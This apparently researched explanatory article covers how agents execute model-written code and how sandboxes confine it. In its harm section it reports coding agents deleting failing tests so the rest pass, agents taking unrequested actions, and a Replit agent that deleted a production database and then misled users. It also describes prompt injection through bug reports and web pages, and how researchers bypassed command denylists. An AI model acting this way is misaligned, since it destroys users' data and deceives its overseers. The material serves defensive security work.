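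The compiler also has limits. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off. It calls GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86, because its own version came to more than 60 KB and Linux allows only 32 KB. The agents started on an assembler and a linker last, and these still had bugs, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Carlini writes that he tried hard to remove several of these limits, but that new features and bug fixes often broke something else.

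This is Anthropic's account of its own model, but the company published the source code, so others can test it. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, has reviewed the code and, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*, was generally impressed. The agents had no internet access, but the model had probably seen the source code of several compilers in training.

### Musk's prediction

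Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and founder of xAI, expects models to bypass source code. According to NDTV, he told a conference in 2026 that people may not bother with coding by the end of the year because "the AI just creates the binary directly", meaning the executable file. He added that such a file could be much more efficient than anything a compiler can produce.

Some evidence supports the claim about efficiency. SuperCoder produced faster code than GCC's highest standard optimisation level for most of its test programs, although it started from GCC's output. A model may also know things that a compiler doesn't, such as what the program is for or which inputs it will receive, and can use this to simplify the code. Programming languages exist largely for people, so a model that never made mistakes might not need them. Models have also improved quickly. Carlini reports that earlier Opus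 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and that compilers written by Opus 4.5 could not yet compile large projects.

A model can make code faster without writing the binary. Claude's largest improvement to the bit-counting function came from changing the C source, which any compiler could then translate. If a model finds a better sequence of instructions, developers can often turn it into a rule, as Liu and colleagues did, and apply that rule to other programs without running the model again.

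Writing binaries directly would also make software harder to maintain. A company that sells a program for both x86 and ARM would need two binaries and would have to make sure they behaved the same way. To change a tax rate, a programmer can edit one line of source code and recompile. With only a binary, a model would have to find every place that depends on the old rate, or rewrite the program and risk new errors elsewhere. People would also find it much harder to check what the program does.

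The experiments so far don't support the idea that models can do without compilers. SuperCoder needed GCC's assembly to produce anything usable, and Carlini's agents used GCC to find their mistakes. These results come from models released up to early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But for Musk's prediction to come true, models would have to become far more accurate on long programs, and as of early October 2026 less than three months remain. Models are far more likely to keep writing source code and using compilers to produce the binary.

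A convincing demonstration would have a model write complete executable files for programs of realistic size, without a compiler or assembler. Independent researchers would then run them on tests the model had never seen. To show that the binary itself was better, they would need to compare it with the best source code the same model could write, compiled with full optimisation. If they compared it with a person's original program, the binary might perform better only because the model chose a better algorithm.

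## How a model's output comes to be executed

A language model's output is text, whether it is C, assembly or hexadecimal bytes, and text does nothing until a program acts on it. The command `rm -r photos`, which deletes a folder on Linux, is harmless in a chat window because the window doesn't run it, and so are the nine bytes of the function that returns the larger number. To run those bytes, a program would have to convert the hexadecimal text back into bytes, place them in memory that the kernel has marked as executable, and direct the processor to the first one. A person can copy the text into a program that runs it, and an agent can do so without waiting for a person.

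### From a tool call to a running process

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for the total value of the goods in a file called `stock.csv`. The software around the model, often called a framework or harness, sends the model this request and a list of tools. For each tool, the list gives a name, a description and the parameters it accepts. The model might use one tool to write a C program and another to compile it. To run the result, it could then output this line:

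```
{"tool": "run_command", "command": "./total stock.csv"}
```

A tool call is a piece of text in an agreed format. The harness parses it by splitting it into the tool's name and parameters and checking them against the list of available tools. If the model has misspelt the name or left out a parameter, the harness returns an error and the model can try again.

The harness may then compare the call with a policy, such as a list of commands that can run without approval. It may also show the command to the user and wait for approval. If nothing stops the call, the harness has the kernel start a new process, and the loader puts `total` into memory like any other program. Unless the harness sets different permissions, the process has the user's permissions, whether the command came from a person or a model.

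When the process ends, the harness adds the program's printed output and any error messages to the text the model has already received. The model can then report the total or call another tool. If the program printed part of a web page, the model reads that text along with the user's instructions, so whoever wrote the page can influence the next tool call.

One call can also start many processes. For example, `make` runs whatever a project's build file lists, so a user who approves it may be approving dozens of commands they haven't seen.

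### Checks before a process starts

The model may refuse a request before any of this software is used. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,050 risky requests, 19 models and three agent frameworks. The requests covered 25 scenarios, such as deleting a system file or stopping an important process. The agents worked in containers, and a script then checked the results, for example whether the file had been deleted.

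The agents refused dangerous operations on files and the operating system more often than code with technical faults. They also refused Python more often than equivalent Bash commands, and code more often than plain-language descriptions of the same operation. The models are now far out of date, so the refusal rates are mainly of historical interest. But the differences between formats may also matter for machine code, which *RedCode* did not include. A model might refuse an operation written in Python but fail to recognise the same operation in a string of bytes.

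*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026) surveys 39 papers on how coding agents execute code. Rashidi checked each paper's details against its source but did not repeat the experiments. In one of the papers, researchers tested 1,709 denylists (lists of forbidden commands) from GitHub projects. A language model proposed other ways to get the same effect as the forbidden commands, and the researchers tried them in a sandbox. Depending on the type of variation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile. A command line usually offers several ways to do the same thing, and a denylist is unlikely to include them all.

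Stricter checks have produced better results. In one study that Rashidi describes, applying a fixed policy before each tool call reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%, assuming the checking software was not compromised. Another system, which compared an agent's actions with a record of its normal behaviour, stopped 94.3% of the prompt injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1% of legitimate runs through. The figures for these two systems and the denylists aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different attacks.

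Human approval works only if the person reads the request. Rashidi describes users as caught between approval fatigue, in which they confirm requests without reading them, and agents that act without control. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, says in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers turn on automatic approval, after which the agent works with all of the developer's permissions.

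Approval also has to apply to what actually runs. A user may approve `./total stock.csv` in the morning, and the agent may have replaced `total` with another program by the afternoon. The chip company NVIDIA advises developers to require new approval each time an action would otherwise break the sandbox's rules, because permission given once for many runs is not an adequate control. Even a short delay between check and use can matter. Rashidi reports that in a test with 66 tasks, a combination of defences reduced the share of runs in which an agent acted on outdated information only from 12% to 8%. The survey also mentions a flaw, which Anthropic has fixed, in early versions of its coding agent Claude Code that could let a project's code run before the user had said whether they trusted the project.

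### Tools that run code unexpectedly

An agent with a tool called `run_command` can obviously run code. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described two less obvious cases in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. Both were flaws that could let a prompt injection run code on the host, and Microsoft has fixed them.

The first involved a search tool. In Microsoft's demonstration, an agent looked for hotels, and the model supplied a city's name. The framework inserted the name into a line of Python and ran that line to filter the results. Because the name became part of a program instead of being treated only as data, a specially written "name" could add its own instructions. The framework checked the line for dangerous terms, but its list of them was incomplete. The repaired version allows only certain kinds of expression, such as comparisons, and a short list of functions.

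The second involved a sandbox in the cloud where agents could run Python. The model's list of tools mistakenly included a function for copying files from the sandbox to the host, and the model could choose where on the host to save a file. Code in the sandbox could therefore leave it through an ordinary tool call, without any fault in the sandbox's isolation. Microsoft removed the function from the list and added a check on where files are saved when developers call the function from their own code.

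Microsoft concludes that a language model is not a security boundary, and that developers should treat any parameter a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. Reviewing an agent's tools therefore means checking what each tool does with its parameters as well as its name. One flaw depended on a line of Python and the other on a file copy, and neither required the model to write machine code.

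OWASP (2025) calls this kind of risk "unexpected code execution". It is the fifth entry in OWASP's list of ten risks for agents, which was developed with more than 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that instructions in ordinary language have opened new ways to run code on someone else's machine. In the talk slides *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes agents that generate or run unsafe code as part of a task, for example because a web page contained a harmful instruction. The description covers commands as well as generated programs, and does not distinguish between scripts and machine code.

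### Four routes for native code

Native code can enter an agent's work in several ways, which differ in how much a person or an automatic filter can check before the code runs.

| Route | Easy to inspect | Hard to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling generated source | source code, build file, compiler options | the compiled program, if nobody knows which source it came from |
| Loading a library into a script | the script, and the library's name, version and origin | the library's instructions |
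| Installing a package with compiled parts | name, publisher, age, installation scripts | ready-compiled files, and everything else the package installs |
| Decoding a file from text | the script that decodes and starts the file | what the decoded instructions do |

Compilation gives a reviewer the most to read. In the stock-list example, a reviewer can read the C source before the agent compiles it, and can compile it on a clean machine instead of relying on the agent's compiled copy. But a build file can also download other files or start other programs, so OWASP advises reviewers to give build files and similar scripts extra scrutiny.

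A script can run native code without a compiler. Many Python libraries for numerical work consist largely of compiled C, and when a script loads one, the compiled code runs in the same process as the interpreter. Python normally stops a script from reading past the end of a list, but the library's native code bypasses that check. The kernel's limits still apply because they cover the whole process. A filter that scans the script can check the library's name and the values passed to it, but not the library's instructions, which aren't in the script. The filter can also compare the library file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the one the publisher lists. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the publisher calculated the hash, but the file could still be unsafe.

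Installing a package can run new code before any program loads it, because some packages run scripts during installation. The package manager may download files already compiled for the user's processor, or download source code and compile it. Language models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and attackers watch for these invented names and publish malicious packages under them. OWASP recommends checking a package's download count, maintainers and age, and being suspicious of any less than 30 days old. These checks can reveal a dubious origin without anyone reading the compiled files, but they can miss a new problem in an established package.

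Only the last route requires the model to output the machine code itself. The model writes the bytes in hexadecimal or another text encoding, and a script decodes them into a file and runs it. A reviewer can read the script, and it should look suspicious, since few ordinary programming tasks need a complete program encoded as text. A policy can block such a file or require the agent to provide source code instead. To find out what the file does, a reviewer would have to disassemble it and work through the instructions. Models still make many mistakes when they write long programs in machine code, so a large file that works is more likely to be a copy of an existing program than one the model composed itself.

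All four routes give the code the permissions of the process it runs in. Blocking one route may not block the others. For example, removing the compiler has no effect on an already compiled library. None of the 17 categories in Rashidi's survey covers the form in which code reaches the processor, and the survey has no figures on how often agents use each route.

### Four causes of harm

Different causes can lead to the same damage, such as a deleted folder. The model may have confused two folder names, the user may have wanted to damage someone else's files, a web page may have contained a hidden instruction, or the agent may have deleted the folder to free disk space. The cause determines which precautions would have helped. In most cases a short script could have done the same damage as machine code.

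A model that confuses two folders can delete the wrong one in Python or in C. Native code adds one important type of mistake, incorrect use of memory. If a program passes the `total` function a length of five for a list of four records, the function reads eight bytes beyond the end and may return a nonsensical total. Python code that tried to read the fifth item in a list of four would stop with an error. A C program that writes beyond the end of a list can overwrite other data, and an attacker who controls the input may be able to exploit this to take over the program.

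One of the studies in Rashidi's survey gave coding agents 105 tasks in C and C++, based on real security flaws from 41 open-source projects. The best combination of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time. The other 76.2% failed on correctness, security or both, so the share with security flaws may be lower. The result still suggests that a user shouldn't trust generated C just because the agent was trying to help.

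Malicious users can run harmful code on their own computers without an agent, but a model can save them time or make up for skills they lack. Guo and colleagues also gave agents 160 prompts asking for eight types of malware. The more capable models tended to write more effective malware, even though they were better at refusing to execute risky code.

When a company runs code for many customers on shared machines, native code poses a different danger. It gives users precise control over instructions and their timing, which can help them exploit flaws in the processor or the kernel. Banning native code reduces this risk but does not remove it, because researchers have shown that the Spectre processor flaw can also be exploited from JavaScript, the scripting language of web pages.

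In **prompt injection**, the user is honest, but someone else has put instructions in material that the agent reads. OWASP lists bug reports, review comments, documentation, error messages and web pages among the possible sources. For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a bug, and the bug report might contain an instruction to send private files to an outside address. The attacker needs only a tool that the agent already has, so a single command can be enough.

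Machine code could make the attack harder to notice, because a user asked to approve a binary can't easily see what it does. But readable formats can mislead people too. OWASP warns of characters that are invisible in most editors and others that change the order in which text appears on screen.

**Agents that exceed their instructions.** An agent may take steps that nobody asked for because they seem useful for the task. OWASP reports that coding agents sometimes delete failing tests so that the rest pass. A study in Rashidi's survey tested for this kind of behaviour by running four agent products with six models on 500 harmless tasks, in about 7,500 runs. When the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code took no unrequested actions. Without that statement, the rate rose to 17.1%. Rashidi suggests that the agent was responding to the statement itself instead of working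 out the limits from the task.

Sotiropoulos describes a more serious example from Replit, a service for writing software with AI. An agent gave itself a maintenance task, deleted a production database (the live data a business depends on), and then gave misleading answers about what it had done. He places this under "rogue agents", the tenth risk on OWASP's list, rather than under unexpected code execution.

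The deletion took one command and no machine code. Checking whether an agent may use a command doesn't settle whether it should use it at that moment. As Rashidi points out, unrequested actions can fall within the permissions an agent already has, and none of the access-control papers in the survey deals with this problem. A user can reduce the damage by giving the agent access only to what the task needs. An agent adding up the value of the stock needs permission to read `stock.csv`, but not to change or delete it.

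## Restrictions applied to the code itself

Some safeguards restrict what a program may contain, from a short list of forbidden Python functions to rules that cover every instruction in a machine-code file. Only some of these safeguards affect native code.

### Filters and restricted interpreters

A filter scans each Python script before it runs and rejects those that use certain functions or modules, which are collections of functions that a script can load. The `os` module, for example, has functions for deleting files and starting programs, so a service that runs Python only for calculations might reject any script that loads it. Lists of forbidden functions and modules, like lists of forbidden commands, are rarely complete.

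A restricted interpreter carries out only the operations its designers included. To total the stock file, it might need arithmetic, lists, loops and one function that returns the records in `stock.csv`. A script run this way can't delete a file because the interpreter has no operation for doing so. Microsoft's repair of Semantic Kernel follows a similar principle.

Both kinds of rule apply only to code that the interpreter runs. The processor runs a compiled library's instructions directly, so a ban on Python's file functions doesn't stop the library from opening a file through a system call. The operator has to either block native libraries or trust the ones it permits, and blocking them all would exclude much of Python's numerical software. Confining native code requires restricting its machine instructions or isolating the whole process.

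### Native Client's rules for machine code

Software fault isolation restricts the form of machine code so that a checker can confirm, before the code runs, that it will stay within its own memory. Wahbe and colleagues proposed the technique in 1993 (*Software Fault Isolation for Robust Compilation*, 2018). Google later used it in Native Client, which let web pages run x86 machine code in the browser. Yee, Sehr and colleagues describe the original version, for 32-bit programs, in *Native Client* (2009). They assumed that a file could contain any code, including code written to attack the user.

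Variable-length instructions make machine code difficult to check. A checker that decodes a file from its first byte might find only harmless instructions, but the program could jump into the middle of one and execute an instruction the checker never decoded.

Native Client divides the code into blocks of 32 bytes, often called bundles, and no instruction may cross from one block into the next. If a five-byte instruction would begin three bytes before the end of a block, the assembler fills those three bytes with instructions that do nothing and puts the five-byte instruction at the start of the next block. An instruction therefore starts at every address in the code that is a multiple of 32.

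The other rules concern jumps. A direct jump, such as `7D 02`, contains its own distance, so the checker can calculate where it goes. An indirect jump takes its destination from a register, whose value may depend on the program's input. Native Client requires the program to mask this value immediately before the jump:

```
and  eax,0xffffffe0
jmp  eax
```

The first instruction sets the last five bits of eax to zero, which rounds the address down to a multiple of 32. If eax contains 70, the jump goes to 64. This may not be what the programmer wanted, but 64 is the start of an instruction that the checker has examined. Both instructions must be in the same block, and no direct jump may go to the second one, so the program can't skip the first.

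Native Client bans instructions that make system calls or change the limits on the program's memory. It also bans `ret`, which takes its destination from memory, because another thread could change that address between a check and the return. To return, the program has to load the address into a register, mask it and jump. The assembler places each call at the end of a block, so that the return address is already a multiple of 32.

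Ordinary reads and writes need no extra instructions, because a 32-bit x86 processor can confine a program to a range of addresses called a segment. Native Client gives each program a 256 MB segment. The program can't modify its code after loading, so it runs the same code that the checker examined.

### How the checker removes the ambiguity

The checker decodes the first instruction, records its address, moves forward by its length and repeats this to the end of the code. It rejects the file if it finds an instruction that it can't decode or doesn't permit, an instruction that crosses a block boundary, or an indirect jump without a mask. It then rejects the file if the destination of any direct jump is not among the recorded addresses.

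Yee and colleagues prove that an accepted program can reach only recorded addresses. Suppose it reached some other address from a recorded instruction. There are three ways it could have got there:

- It continued to the next instruction. But the checker recorded the address after each instruction.
- It made a direct jump. But the checker confirmed the destination of every direct jump.
- It made an indirect jump. But the mask made the destination a multiple of 32, and the checker recorded every such address in the code.

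All three lead to a contradiction. The bytes can still be decoded differently from other starting points, but the program cannot reach those points. Junk bytes that mislead a disassembler don't help either, because the checker rejects any file that jumps to an unrecorded address.

The checker has fewer than 600 C statements and processes about 30 MB of code per second. Because it examines the finished machine code, the compiler, which is far larger, does not have to be trusted, and it makes no difference whether a compiler, a person or a language model wrote the instructions.

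Even a small checker can contain mistakes. When Yee and colleagues tested theirs on randomly altered programs, they at first found critical faults. Some processors also froze when they executed instructions with unusual prefix bytes, so the researchers limited programs to prefixes with a known use.

### Newer systems and their cost

On SPEC2000, a standard set of demanding programs, Native Client's rules made programs about 5% slower on average, with individual results ranging from 1% faster to 13% slower. Files grew by 3% to 58%, mostly because of the padding, and the largest slowdowns occurred when the processor had to wait for instructions that no longer fitted in its fast memory. *The Effect of Instruction Padding on SFI Overhead* (Emamdoost and McCamant, 2018) reports that permitting some overlapping instructions, if those were also safe, reduced running time on 32-bit x86 by an average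 of 8.6%.

ARM64 needs no such blocks, because all its instructions are four bytes long and start at multiples of four. Yedidia (2024), in *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, uses this in a system known as LFI. Each program has a sandbox of 4 GiB, and the register x21 always contains the address where it begins. Take an instruction that loads a value from the address in x1:

```
ldr  x0,[x1]
```

LFI can replace it with two instructions:

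```
add  x18,x21,w1,uxtw
ldr  x0,[x18]
```

The name w1 refers to the lower 32 bits of x1. The `add` combines them with the upper 32 bits of x21 and puts the result in x18. If the sandbox begins at hexadecimal 5 00000000 and x1 contains 9 00001234, which is outside it, the program loads from 5 00001234, which is inside. A valid address stays the same. For many loads and stores, one ARM64 instruction can both compute the address and access memory, so the protection adds almost no overhead.

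The checker confirms that nothing changes x21, that only this form of `add` changes x18, and that every memory access uses a safe register or form of address. A program that jumps straight to the load is still confined, because x18 always contains an address in the sandbox. To access a file, the program must call LFI's runtime, the trusted software that loads the program and handles its requests.

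| System | Processor | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Native Client, 2009 | 32-bit x86 | about 5% |
| Native Client, later version | ARM | under 5% |
| Native Client, later version | x86-64 | about 7% |
| LFI, 2024 | ARM64 | 6.4% and 7.3% on two machines |
| LFI, 2025 | ARM64 | 6.9% |
| LFI, 2025 | x86-64 | 7.1% |

The figures for the later Native Client come from Sehr, Muth and colleagues' *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures*, and the 2025 figures come from Yedidia and Garfinkel's *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*. The researchers used different programs and machines, so the table is not a ranking of the systems. On x86-64, LFI again uses 32-byte blocks.

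LLVM's documentation describes a faster mode that confines only writes and jumps. This mode reduced the slowdown on ARM64 to 1.6%, but it lets code read data outside its sandbox, so it is unsuitable for code that might look for passwords.

LFI's ARM64 rules apply to one instruction at a time, so a computer can test every possible instruction. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, tested all 4.3 billion possible four-byte values. For each one the checker accepts, they used a formal model of the processor to prove that the instruction can't successfully access memory outside the sandbox and leaves the reserved registers in a safe state. This took about 20 hours on 160 processor cores for each of two versions of LFI, and they found no faults in the checker. Earlier versions of the checker had permitted instructions that changed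 registers in ways the developers had not expected. The proof doesn't cover the x86-64 version or the runtime.

LFI is beginning to move out of research. Karp (2026), in *Fwd*, passed on the abstract of a talk by Yedidia, which mentions plans to use LFI for Android's media software and an experiment with Firefox's JavaScript engine. Putting a whole interpreter in such a sandbox solves the problem with Python filters, because the rules then cover the interpreter and any native library it loads. The libraries have to be recompiled first, since ordinary compiled code rarely passes the checker.

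### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction set designed so that programs can be checked for safety. Ordinary processors can't execute it directly, so a runtime checks each program and usually translates it into native code. *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Haas, Rossberg and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a joint design by engineers from the four major browser makers.

The function that returns the larger of two numbers could look like this in WebAssembly's text form:

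```
(func (param i32 i32) (result i32)
  local.get 0
  local.get 1
  local.get 0
  local.get 1
  i32.ge_s
  select)
```

The instructions add values to and remove them from a stack. The first two `local.get` instructions put both numbers on the stack as possible results, and the next two put them there again for the comparison. `i32.ge_s` replaces the second pair with 1 if the first number is at least as large as the second, and with 0 otherwise. `select` then removes this value and keeps the first number if it was 1, or the second if it was 0.

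Each instruction has fixed types for the values it takes and produces. The prefix `i32` stands for a 32-bit integer, and `_s` means the comparison treats the numbers as signed. The runtime can therefore work out the types of the values on the stack at every point without running the program. If a model left out the first `local.get`, `select` would be one value short and the runtime would reject the program.

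A branch in WebAssembly can go only to the start of a loop or the end of a block that surrounds it, so it can never land in the middle of an instruction. Because of this structured control flow, a runtime can check a program in a single pass.

The program's main storage is an array of bytes called linear memory. The program stops if it tries to read or write outside this array. Its code and return addresses are stored elsewhere, so it can't overwrite them. It can store native machine code in linear memory, such as the nine bytes from the first example, but only as data. It can't jump to that code, as a developer writing as sunfishcode explains in a discussion of the Wasmtime runtime.

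WebAssembly also has no instruction for making a system call. According to Wasmtime's *Security* page, a program can reach the outside world only through functions that the host, the software running it, explicitly supplies. For files, Wasmtime uses a standard set of functions called WASI, which gives a program access only to the files and directories the host chooses. For a program that totals the stock, the host could allow access to the directory containing `stock.csv` and supply no network functions.

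WebAssembly can slow programs more than software fault isolation does. Yedidia compared LFI with several WebAssembly runtimes on seven programs. Wasmtime was 47% slower than native code on one machine and 67% slower on the other. The fastest WebAssembly version, which Yedidia had modified for speed, was about 16% slower on both machines, and LFI was 6% to 7% slower. Yedidia developed LFI, and the runtimes may have improved since 2024. WebAssembly has the advantage that the same file can run on different processors.

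### Faults in the runtime and generous hosts

A valid WebAssembly program can still escape if the runtime translates it incorrectly. The runtime checks the program before translating it, so a compiler bug can turn a safe memory access into native code that reaches outside the program's memory. Some runtimes translate with LLVM, which Yedidia notes has more than two million lines of code and hundreds of known bugs that make it produce incorrect code. Wasmtime normally uses Cranelift, a smaller compiler with about 200,000 lines. Wasmtime also leaves 2 GB of unused addresses in front of each program's memory, so that one kind of addressing error stops the program instead of exposing other data.

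LFI checks the code after compilation, so it should reject unsafe code that a compiler produces by mistake. But LFI's runtime controls which files a program can open, and a fault in the runtime could give the program access it shouldn't have.

Processor flaws such as Spectre affect both approaches, because programs that don't trust each other often share one process. LFI's design prevents one of the three kinds of Spectre attack that Yedidia considers, but preventing the other two requires a feature of newer ARM processors. Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware-Assisted Fault Isolation*, propose adding support for this kind of isolation to processors, partly to protect against such attacks.

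The host can also weaken the isolation, even when the checker and runtime work correctly. If it supplies a function that runs any command on the computer, a program can use that function to delete files outside its sandbox. A function that prints text can also be dangerous because, according to Wasmtime's documentation, some terminals treat certain sequences of characters as instructions, which can write to files or run commands. Wasmtime now replaces these sequences with harmless text when a program prints to a terminal.

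A program's results may also cause damage if the host trusts them. Suppose a sandboxed program decodes a picture and reports its size, which the host uses to decide how much data to copy. A false size could make the host overwrite its own memory. Yedidia and Garfinkel describe RLBox, a tool that marks all values from a sandbox as untrusted. The host's code won't compile if it uses one without checking it. The programmer still has to write a check that catches false values.

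### Checking confinement and checking purpose

A checker can confirm that code is confined without any information about its purpose. Suppose a developer gives the nine-byte function a masked return, so that it meets Native Client's rules, and then makes a few changes.

| Version | Checker | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | accepts | returns the larger number |
| 7C instead of 7D | accepts | returns the smaller number |
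| 7D 01 instead of 7D 02 | rejects | jumps into the middle of an instruction for some inputs |
| With a system call that only reads the clock | rejects | does no damage |

The checker accepts the second version because returning the wrong number doesn't break any rule about memory or jumps. It rejects the last one even though the call is harmless. No checker can decide for every program whether it stays within its memory, as Sotoudeh and Yedidia point out, so this one accepts only code in a form it can verify.

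This makes the method useful for code that nobody can read. A program compiled under these rules could have meaningless names, thousands of false branches and a private instruction set with its own interpreter. An analyst might need weeks to understand it, but the checker could confirm in seconds that it is confined. Most existing executable files, including harmless ones, would fail the check because their compilers didn't follow the rules. A user who receives only such a file needs its source code, a tool that can rewrite the file, or another kind of sandbox.

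Confinement also doesn't protect the data inside the sandbox. If `total` reads past the end of its list, the WebAssembly version may still return a wrong total without an error, because the extra bytes are in the program's own memory. WebAssembly's *Security* page notes that data in linear memory can overwrite neighbouring data, because the runtime checks only the limits of the whole region. An attacker who controls the input may be able to use this kind of fault to change what the program does with the functions available to it. A program can also run forever without accessing anything outside its memory, so the host needs a separate time limit.

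A program can do damage with the functions the host grants it, even when the code is valid and the runtime has no faults. A program that may write to a folder can replace a correct stock list with a false one, and a program with access to both the stock file and a network function can send the file to a stranger. The checker can't distinguish these actions from a correction or upload the user wanted. The host can prevent them by granting read access only and leaving out the network function, if the task allows it.

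## Isolation by the operating system and by virtual machines

The kernel's restrictions apply to code in any form, whereas WebAssembly and software fault isolation protect the host only if the code comes in a form that their checkers accept. On 64-bit x86 Linux, a Python script, a compiled C program and a program that a model wrote byte by byte would all typically open a file with system call number 257, `openat`. The kernel checks which process made the call, what that process may do and which file it named, so a rule that keeps a process away from a file works against all three programs.

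This is useful for agents, because nobody can list in advance what they will run. NVIDIA says it prefers operating-system controls because coding agents execute arbitrary code by design.

The form of the code matters more when the kernel or the processor has a flaw. Some kernel flaws appear only when a program passes unusual arguments, arranges its memory in a particular way or makes two requests at almost the same time. Python's standard functions rarely do any of this, but native code can. Native code can also use instructions that compilers seldom produce, like the ones that froze some processors during tests of Native Client. An operator who lets Python scripts load native libraries should therefore choose a sandbox as if every program were handwritten machine code.

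### One file request in four sandboxes

Suppose the program meant to total `stock.csv` tries to open `/home/anna/letters.txt`, a private file on the host. The table shows what happens to the request in four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What handles the request | What the program shares with the host | What would have to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process with a system-call filter | the host's kernel | the kernel and, by default, the user's files | the filter's rules, or the kernel code behind a permitted call |
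| Container | the host's kernel, using the container's own files | the kernel | the container's settings, the software that starts it, or the kernel |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, which runs as an ordinary program | the host's kernel, but only through gVisor | gVisor's kernel, and then the restrictions around it or the host's kernel |
| Firecracker microVM | the virtual machine's kernel | the hypervisor and the hardware | usually the virtual machine's kernel, and then the hypervisor, or Firecracker and the restrictions around it |

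A Linux process can install a system-call filter with a feature called seccomp. The harness starts a process, installs the filter and then loads the generated program. The kernel runs the filter before each system call, and the filter allows the call, makes it fail or ends the process. The program can't remove the filter or avoid it by starting another program. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) notes that the restriction also covers a process's descendants.

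The filter receives only the system call's number and the values in certain registers. For `openat`, one register holds the memory address of the file's name, but the filter can't read the name stored there, so it can't permit `stock.csv` and refuse `letters.txt`. The harness can instead open `stock.csv` itself, pass the open file to the program and forbid the program to open any others. Another Linux feature, Landlock, can restrict a process to chosen folders.

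Linux has several system calls that open files, and a good filter has to cover them all. It also has to reject the older 32-bit way of making system calls, in which the same numbers stand for different requests. A Python script would hardly ever use the 32-bit calls, but handwritten machine code might.

A container gives the program a different set of files. When the program tries to open `/home/anna/letters.txt`, the kernel looks among the container's files and reports that no such file exists. But if the operator has made Anna's home folder available inside the container, the kernel opens the letters as usual. Containers normally have a system-call filter too. Docker, which makes the best-known container tools, warns in *What is Sandbox Security?* that the default settings are permissive and that a kernel vulnerability bypasses all of these controls. The container software can also be faulty.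 Rashidi gives the example of runc, which starts containers for many agent sandboxes and had a flaw, since fixed, that let a specially made container reach the host's files.

gVisor, developed by Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel imitates Linux but runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts the request for the letters and looks for the file among those the operator has provided. gVisor has to ask the host's kernel for help with some tasks, such as reading a real file, but it uses a limited set of system calls. According to *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024), gVisor filters its own system calls strictly and isolates itself from the host with standard Linux features. It also uses Go, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. A program that took control of gVisor's kernel would therefore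 still be in a restricted process.

Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services developed for its Lambda service, runs the program in a microVM, a virtual machine with very few simulated devices. The microVM has its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, which looks for the letters on a virtual disk. That disk is typically one large file on the host, and it doesn't contain Anna's home folder. To read from the disk, the guest kernel requests a numbered block and Firecracker reads the matching part of the file, so the host's kernel never receives the name `/home/anna/letters.txt`.

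*Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) reports that Firecracker consists of about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. A program called the jailer confines the Firecracker process on the host, and a filter limits its system calls.

The arrangements differ most when the host's kernel has a flaw in a system call that the program may use. In a filtered process or a container, the program can reach the faulty code directly and may gain control of the host. With gVisor, the call goes to gVisor's own kernel, which doesn't contain the faulty code and may never make the corresponding call to the host. In a microVM, the guest kernel is also Linux and may well have the same flaw, but controlling it gives the program only what is inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, the program would need another flaw, either in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of the host's kernel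 that serves as the hypervisor. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* calls this a materially stronger boundary, which the usual container-escape bugs don't affect.

As with WebAssembly, none of these arrangements protects a file that the operator has deliberately made writable.

### Start-up time, memory and speed

According to the developers' figures reported in *Study of Firecracker MicroVM*, a Firecracker microVM can begin running an application within 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB to the memory its kernel and programs use. One host can create up to 150 microVMs a second. *Mewz* (2024) explains that Firecracker starts faster and uses less memory than conventional virtual machines because it simulates less hardware.

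*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) reports much longer start-up times. Docker took 0.57 seconds, gVisor 0.68, Kata Containers 1.9 and Firecracker 2.4. Kata Containers runs containers inside small virtual machines. These times include starting any virtual machine and then the container, with all files already downloaded, whereas the 125 milliseconds cover only the boot. The paper also presents a competing product, Edera, so its comparison isn't fully independent.

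Whether two seconds matter depends on how often the harness creates a sandbox. An agent that runs 200 commands in one Firecracker sandbox waits 2.4 seconds once. With a new sandbox for every command, it would wait eight minutes, compared with just under two minutes for Docker. A service can also reduce the wait by starting virtual machines in advance or returning a used sandbox to an earlier state. Rashidi's survey describes DeltaBox, a system that saves only what has changed since the last saved state, which cuts saving and restoring to less than ten milliseconds.

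Once a program is running, its ordinary instructions execute directly on the processor in all four arrangements. gVisor handles system calls slowly because it has to intercept each one. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* reports high overheads for system calls and slower input and output.

How much this slows a program depends on how many system calls it makes. If they take up a fraction f of its running time and come to take k times as long, the whole program takes 1 + f(k − 1) times as long. If each call took three times as long under gVisor, a program that spends 2% of its time on system calls would take 4% longer, and one that spends half its time on them would take twice as long. Multiplying matrices is closer to the first case, and compiling a project with thousands of small files is closer to the second.

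Memory use also affects speed. *Goldilocks Isolation* found that copying data in memory was noticeably slower in gVisor and Firecracker than in the other systems it tested. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured how much programs slow each other down. One program ran for 80 minutes while seven other, memory-intensive programs started at ten-minute intervals.

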